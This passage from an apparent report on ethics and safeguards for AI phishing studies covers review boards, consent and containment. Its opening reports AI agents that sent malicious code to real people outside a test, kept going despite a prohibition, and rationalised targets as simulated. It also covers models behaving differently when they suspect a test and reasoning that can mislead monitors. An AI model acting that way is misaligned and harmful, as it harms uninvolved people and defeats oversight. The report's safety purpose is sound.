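AISI had not told the agents to deceive people, but it had not told them to avoid social engineering either. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Clearer instructions might have prevented the attack.

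Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by restarting the task in a simulation just before the agent submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work partly from summaries of their earlier work, and the researchers edited this summary to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section stating that it should not attack, and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

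A direct prohibition made a large difference but did not always work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would often appear in the original prompt rather than a summary, and that a model might follow them more reliably in the prompt. Other models besides Mythos 5 also had this problem. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the test. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not, but it more often suspected that researchers were testing its alignment, so it may be less restrained in situations that don't look like a test.

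Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The same kind of mistake could be more likely in a phishing study, where researchers tell the agent that its targets are consenting volunteers. The agent might treat anyone it comes across, such as the choir director, as part of the study. Its task would also be to deceive people, so deception would not be a sign that anything had gone wrong.

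In Gressel and colleagues' romance study, the AI sent a link it had been told not to send. The link was harmless and went to a volunteer, but this case too shows that telling a system not to send something doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### Limits on whom the system can contact

AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected. In a phishing study, the first step is a fixed list of recipients that the AI system can't change. The system can write a message for "volunteer 27" and pass it to a separate program, which looks up the address and should reject copies to anyone else. The system never needs the password to an email account.

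A recipient list alone would not have stopped the July attack, because the agent reached people through GitHub and a file-transfer service. A phishing agent that researches volunteers online should therefore be able to read web pages but not create accounts, fill in forms or post comments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the organisation made before resuming its highest-risk tests: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring the tests as they run, and reassessing their design.

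A person should also approve each message before it goes out, as happened at Braunschweig. If each check there took 30 seconds, checking all 3,310 personalised emails would have taken about 28 hours, which is not much for a study of that size. The reviewer should look for real people's names, sensitive information and false claims that could cause trouble if someone passed them on.

Judging the message itself is safer than judging the AI system's reasons for sending it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model's bad reasoning can make a harmful action look acceptable to whoever is monitoring it. They add that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

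Approving every message is harder in a live conversation. A phone agent can't wait for permission between sentences, so a researcher would have to listen in and be ready to end the call. In text chats, researchers could let ordinary replies through and hold back messages with links, attachments or names not yet mentioned. Chatterbox adds a further safeguard by answering only people who write to it first. A phishing study has to make first contact, so it can't fully copy this, but it can prevent the AI from starting a conversation with anyone who isn't a volunteer.

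Finally, researchers need to be able to notice when the system should be stopped, and to stop it. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends practising emergency shutdowns and giving AI agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In a phishing study, shutting down the system doesn't take back emails it has already sent. Researchers should also be able to disable every link at once, and should keep a record of everyone the system contacted so that they can send a correction the same day.

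These limits make a test less realistic. A criminal's AI agent could write to the choir director first, pretending to be a new singer, to find out when the choir rehearses. Researchers who want to measure that kind of attack could recruit the choir director as well as the teacher, and ask each of them for permission.

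## Who approves these tests and what rules have been proposed

Someone has to check that researchers ask the choir director for permission, finalize the list of recipients and read the messages before they go out. At a university, an ethics board usually does this, but a company or newspaper may have no one responsible for it.

### Gaps in required review

The Common Rule applies only to research with a federal connection, so an AI company that pays for its own phishing test, or an independent evaluator funded by private donors, may not need an ethics board's approval. The rule also does not count journalism as research. Harvard's committee approved the study of older people in California, but if Reuters had run a similar test without academic partners, the rule would not have required a board to review it.

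One team sought $20,000 on Manifund, a website where private donors fund projects, to expand its tests of simulated phishing emails, text messages and voice calls on older adults. A grant like this doesn't bring a study under the Common Rule, but researchers at a university may still need approval under the university's own policy.

Some researchers have no ethics board to review their work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people try out ways of controlling what an AI agent may do. The researchers state that they had no access to an ethics board, so nobody formally reviewed the study. The study posed little risk, but a team in the same position could also send phishing emails without a review.

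McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check how often papers from two large AI conferences reported ethics review. Among papers that collected data from people, 53.6% at NeurIPS reported independent review, but only 9.9% at AAAI did. Across both conferences, 17.5% reported informed consent. Some researchers may have had approval and not mentioned it. Others had probably paid people to label data, and researchers disagree about whether those workers count as participants.

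### Review by universities and governments

An organisation without an ethics board can work with a university that has one. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, did this with several universities. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the system to argue either for or against the theory.

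MIT's board deemed the study exempt, but the researchers warned people on the consent form that they might receive inaccurate information. In the first experiment, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale among people whose AI argued for it. After learning that the AI had misled them, they had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. Their average belief ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start.

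That result is encouraging for debriefing, but phishing researchers have a harder task because they can't correct a volunteer's embarrassment at having clicked the way they could correct a false belief.

Governments can also set up their own committees. *RealityTest* (2026), which AISI lists among its work, studied how people ask AI systems whether they are human. An internal committee at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of, reviewed the study's ethics and data protection, so the government was reviewing its own research. The case was easy because participants only described how they would respond in imagined conversations, and the consent form told them so.

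### A company's own test of manipulation

Google DeepMind has run a much larger study that involved deception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested how well the company's model Gemini 3 Pro could change what people believe and do. The researchers ran nine studies covering three topics in three countries, with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India).

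Each person rated a view or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, on half of these people and not to deceive the other half. Everyone then gave a second rating and had a chance to act on it with what they thought was real money.

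| Topic | What the researchers told people | What people could do with their bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Local civic non-profits were partners in the experiment | Donate some of it ($3, £3 or ₹180) to a non-profit |
| Finance | They were testing an AI investment platform | Invest some of an extra bonus ($1, £1 or ₹180) |
| Health | They were testing an AI health platform | Give some of it up for a trial of a food supplement |

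The non-profits, funds and supplements did not exist. Akbulut and colleagues also barred participants from leaving the browser window so nobody could look up the non-profits. They call the donations "ostensible", which suggests participants received their full bonuses. They don't say in the main text what participants had consented to, so it is unclear whether participants knew to expect deception.

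The debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz. Phishing researchers could use a similar quiz to check whether people have understood what happened to them.

Compared with the cards, the model had the most effect in finance and the least in health. In the public policy chats, it used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use such techniques and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, but the two versions were often about equally good at changing people's minds. Grading a model's messages for manipulation is therefore a poor guide to how well they work, which is a reason to test on people. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a test in one country covers the others.

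Everything happened on a website that people had signed up to use, so this was not a live test. But a company that wanted to send phishing emails to people's own inboxes could submit its plan to the same kind of committee.

### For and against internal boards

Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee supervised the studies. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as an internal review board chaired by independent academics. Microsoft Research has had its own ethics review programme since 2013.

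The main argument for an internal board is that a company might otherwise have no review at all. Its members can also see an unreleased model that the company wouldn't show to outsiders, and they may understand it better. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, notes that institutional committees may not know what the latest models can do. Reviewers who have never seen an AI agent build a profile of someone may not think to ask what happens if the agent profiles the wrong person.

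The argument against review by a company's own board is that the company benefits from the research. McKee thinks reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome, a standard that is difficult for employees who own shares to meet. If a model can't go on sale until the phishing test is finished, a board that delays the test costs its own employer money. The company may also prefer a test design that makes its model look harmless.

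An independent chair helps, but the other members can outvote the chair. Akbulut and colleagues don't report, at least in the main text, how many members work for the company, what changes the committee asked for or whether it can stop a study. University boards have conflicts of interest too, since universities want grants and publicity. But the Common Rule requires each board to include at least one person from outside the institution and bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

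An internal board is much better than nothing, but for a test that deceives people in their own inboxes, a company should give outsiders a majority on the board, let the board stop the study, and publish the board's decision with any conditions. A company can do this even if the model is unreleased, because outside members can sign confidentiality agreements. Participants should not have to sign such agreements, which McKee warns may frighten people out of reporting real risks.

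### Conference rules

Security conferences also check the ethics of papers submitted to them. USENIX required an appendix on ethics for its 2026 security symposium but only recommends one for 2027. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds.

USENIX also refers authors to its more detailed 2026 guidelines, where it tells them to consider carefully whether deception is necessary, explain the decision in the paper and generally debrief people even after mild deception. Authors can't justify a study by pointing to similar published studies. They also can't rely on an ethics board's approval, because boards may not understand security research. ACM CCS, another leading conference, takes the same position in its 2026 template and follows the USENIX guidelines.

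These rules cover researchers whom the Common Rule does not, including those at companies. But reviewers see the paper only after the volunteers have received the emails. Rejecting it may discourage other teams from running similar tests, but it doesn't help any volunteers who were upset. A company that reports its results only in the documents it publishes with a new model avoids conference review.

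The rules also keep changing. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. When USENIX made ethics sections mandatory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked one. Some interviewees worried that stricter rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors having a language model write the section. The paper mentions two previous proposals for reviewing studies earlier, by registering them in advance and by setting up review boards shared by several institutions. A shared board would be especially useful to small evaluators, who could send it a phishing plan before contacting anyone.

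### Recruitment platforms

Many researchers find participants through Prolific, which has its own rules on deception. According to Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*, researchers may use deception only if their method needs it, and may invite only people who have said they are comfortable with deceptive studies. They must debrief everyone, including people who drop out, and should let them withdraw their consent afterwards.

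The opt-in is a weak form of authorised deception. People tick a box once, and Prolific's *What are deception studies* explains that they can't tell which later studies will deceive them. Someone who ticked it expecting a marketing survey may not have considered that she could receive a fake email that appears to come from her choir.

Prolific is much stricter about personal data. In a deceptive study, researchers may not collect identifying information or pretend to, even with a disclaimer. This rules out a copy of a login page, even one that stores nothing. It also seems to rule out live spear phishing, which requires at least a name and an address. Researchers can still run role plays with invented secrets or openly ask people to judge messages.

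These conditions don't replace an ethics board. Prolific asks researchers to give participants the board's contact details "if you have ethics approval", which implies that some studies don't have approval.

### Guidance from AI organisations and universities

McKee's proposals are the most relevant from AI research, although he doesn't discuss phishing. He wants independent review before any data collection, a strong reason for any deception, debriefing as soon as data collection ends, and pay for people who leave early. He also warns against pressuring a company's own employees to take part, which matters because an AI developer can phish its own staff more easily than anyone else.

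Other guidance deals mostly with measurement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles, four on whether a study's conclusions are valid and one on whether others can check them. None of the principles is about how to treat participants. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gathers advice from safety experts at its member AI companies. AISI's fraud research used rubrics to score the responses of 14 models in more than 20,000 evaluations, a method that involves no human targets.

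Neither AISI nor the Frontier Model Forum appears to have published guidance on live social-engineering tests. An American laboratory could ask the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government, whether it has such guidance.

University boards have more to offer, since they have dealt with deception for decades:

- Researchers must show that alternatives to deception are inadequate and watch for distress, according to BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*.
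- If a low-risk study's consent form doesn't disclose the deception, it goes to a higher level of review under University of Arizona's *Deception Research* (2022). This is a sensible principle for phishing tests, where the people who know least need the board most.
- University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires a debriefing statement with the lead researcher's name and contact details, and an explanation of why the deception was necessary.
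- University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* includes sample consent wording that promises to delete the data of anyone who withdraws after the debriefing.

Maine calls its sample wording "authorized deception", but one version says only that the form "does not include complete information", so the term's meaning has shifted here too.

### Publishing the attack materials

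After a test, researchers have to decide whether to release the prompts, messages and software. Other researchers need them to check the results, but criminals might also want them. USENIX uses phishing as an example of this problem, because findings about why people fall for it help both defenders and attackers.

For 2027, USENIX will accept a paper only if its authors release whatever can be public. They may withhold material that attackers could use or that could harm the people in the study, but they have to explain why. Francia and colleagues published the prompt they used to generate their phishing emails, along with a few sample messages with the details altered.

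The danger of releasing a study's materials depends on how much work they save a criminal. A short prompt asking for a phishing email saves almost none, since anyone can write one. A prompt that researchers have refined over hundreds of attempts, to get round a model's refusals or raise the emails' click rate, saves more. A complete program that finds people online, profiles them and emails them saves even more, and researchers should share it only with people they have vetted. They can always publish the consent form, the debriefing and the overall results, which are of little use to an attacker.

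Publishing personalised messages also creates a privacy problem that deleting names doesn't solve. For example, anyone who knows a choir could work out who received an email about its Thursday rehearsal and new alto section. Researchers should publish similar invented messages instead, or get the recipient's permission first.

Researchers should settle all this with the board before the test, because a striking result will make them more tempted to publish everything they used to get it.

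### The proposed rules side by side

The last column of the table covers laws and regulations, along with the narrower rules of professions, platforms and conferences. For example, the American Psychological Association (APA) code applies only to the association's members, and Prolific's conditions apply only to researchers who recruit there.

| Item | Proposed rule | Do sources agree? | Who has to follow it? |
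|---|---|---|---|
| Consent wording | Tell people at least that they will be deceived | No. University of Maine accepts "incomplete information", while Francia and colleagues named the phishing | Researchers under the Common Rule must disclose the procedures, unless a board alters or waives consent |
| Exclusions | Recruit adults only, and screen for distress | Partly. Screening protects people at risk but may hide the danger to them | The Common Rule limits its exemption for benign interventions to adults |
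| Forbidden lures | Avoid lures that could cause severe distress | Mostly. They disagree on fake login pages, which Prolific bans and the German hospital used | APA members, for severe distress; Prolific users, for fake data collection |
| Data limits | Store no passwords, and keep little else | Yes | Anyone the GDPR covers must limit personal data |
| Message approval | Have a person read every message first | Some researchers do this, but few have discussed it | Nobody |
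| Stop rules | Let people leave, and pause the test if they are distressed | Yes on leaving; few studies set a threshold for pausing | The Common Rule protects the right to leave |
| Debriefing | Tell everyone, including dropouts | Mostly. University of Maine lets a board skip it if it would do more harm than the deception | APA members; researchers with a Common Rule waiver, "whenever appropriate" |
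| Data withdrawal | Offer deletion after the debriefing | Mostly. Researchers at Braunschweig said anonymity made it impossible | APA members |
| Complaints | Publish how many people complained or withdrew | Few address it, and it is not on McKee's list of things to report | The Common Rule requires reports of unexpected problems to the board, but not publication |
| Attack materials | Release what others need to check the work, and hold back what helps criminals | They agree on the aim but not on where to draw the line | Authors of USENIX papers must release materials or explain why not |

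The rules agree most on what should happen after the deception and least on what to tell participants before it. This may be because debriefing is little trouble for researchers, while a fuller consent form might change their results. No law or regulation in the table deals specifically with live phishing tests. None of the rules includes message approval, which would prevent some of the worst mistakes.

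### A test on 500 adults

Suppose an AI laboratory wants to know whether its new model is better at spear phishing than its previous one. It plans to recruit 500 adults in the US, about five times as many as Heiding and colleagues tested, and send each one email written by one of the two models. The laboratory is funding the test with its own money and has no university partner, so the Common Rule probably doesn't apply, but it asks an outside board to review the test anyway.

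The board would first need to see that 500 people are enough to answer the study's question. By the earlier calculation, 250 people per group are enough to tell click rates of 20% and 11% apart, but not 20% and 15%. If the smaller difference would change what the laboratory does, the study needs more than 500 people.

The laboratory proposes a consent form like the one suggested earlier for the retired teacher, which names the simulated phishing and offers a stop word. The laboratory would exclude its own employees, and anyone who reports a recent fraud or bereavement could judge messages openly instead. Neither model could use lures about illness, death, arrest, debt or a relative in trouble.

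The board would also want to see the technical plan. The models can't change the recipient list, the links lead only to the debriefing page, and the laboratory deletes the profiles when the test ends. A person checks each message against the profile it was based on, which takes about 17 hours at two minutes per message.

The laboratory then needs a plan for people who are upset, including someone ready to take calls on the day. If the click rates are 20% and 11%, about 78 people will click. If they react like the staff at the German hospital, between 13 and 47 of them will feel at least moderately scared. The number may be lower, because the hospital staff had typed into a fake login page and these volunteers will only have opened a link.

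Researchers could start a test with 50 people and phone everyone who clicks before testing more. If one person is seriously distressed, they would pause the test and the board would decide whether to continue. Even if nobody is, the true share of people the test would seriously distress could be as high as about 6%.

Everyone would get a full explanation at the end, with a form for deleting their data. The laboratory would publish how many people declined after reading the consent form, and how many complained, used the stop word or withdrew. It would release the consent form, the results and some invented sample emails, but not the profiling software.

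A board could approve all of this and its members could still disagree about whether the test should be live, and what to tell people:

- A defender of partial disclosure would take the word "phishing" off the consent form, because the new model's advantage might be in fooling people who are not on guard.
- Supporters of authorised deception would insist on a warning but might differ over the wording, since Miller and colleagues' notice is general and Um would want it to name the kind of deception.
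- Someone who prefers full disclosure would ask why any email needs to reach an inbox, when the laboratory could openly show each of the 500 people messages from both models and detect smaller differences that way.
- A supporter of institutional permission would say that 500 people who signed up for phishing are unlike everyone else, and would look for an employer willing to include several thousand staff.

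The laboratory could settle part of the argument between the first and third positions by starting with the open comparison. If the new model did much better than the other, the laboratory might not need a live test. If the two models did about equally well, the defender of partial disclosure could fairly reply that people reading carefully at a desk had missed the difference.
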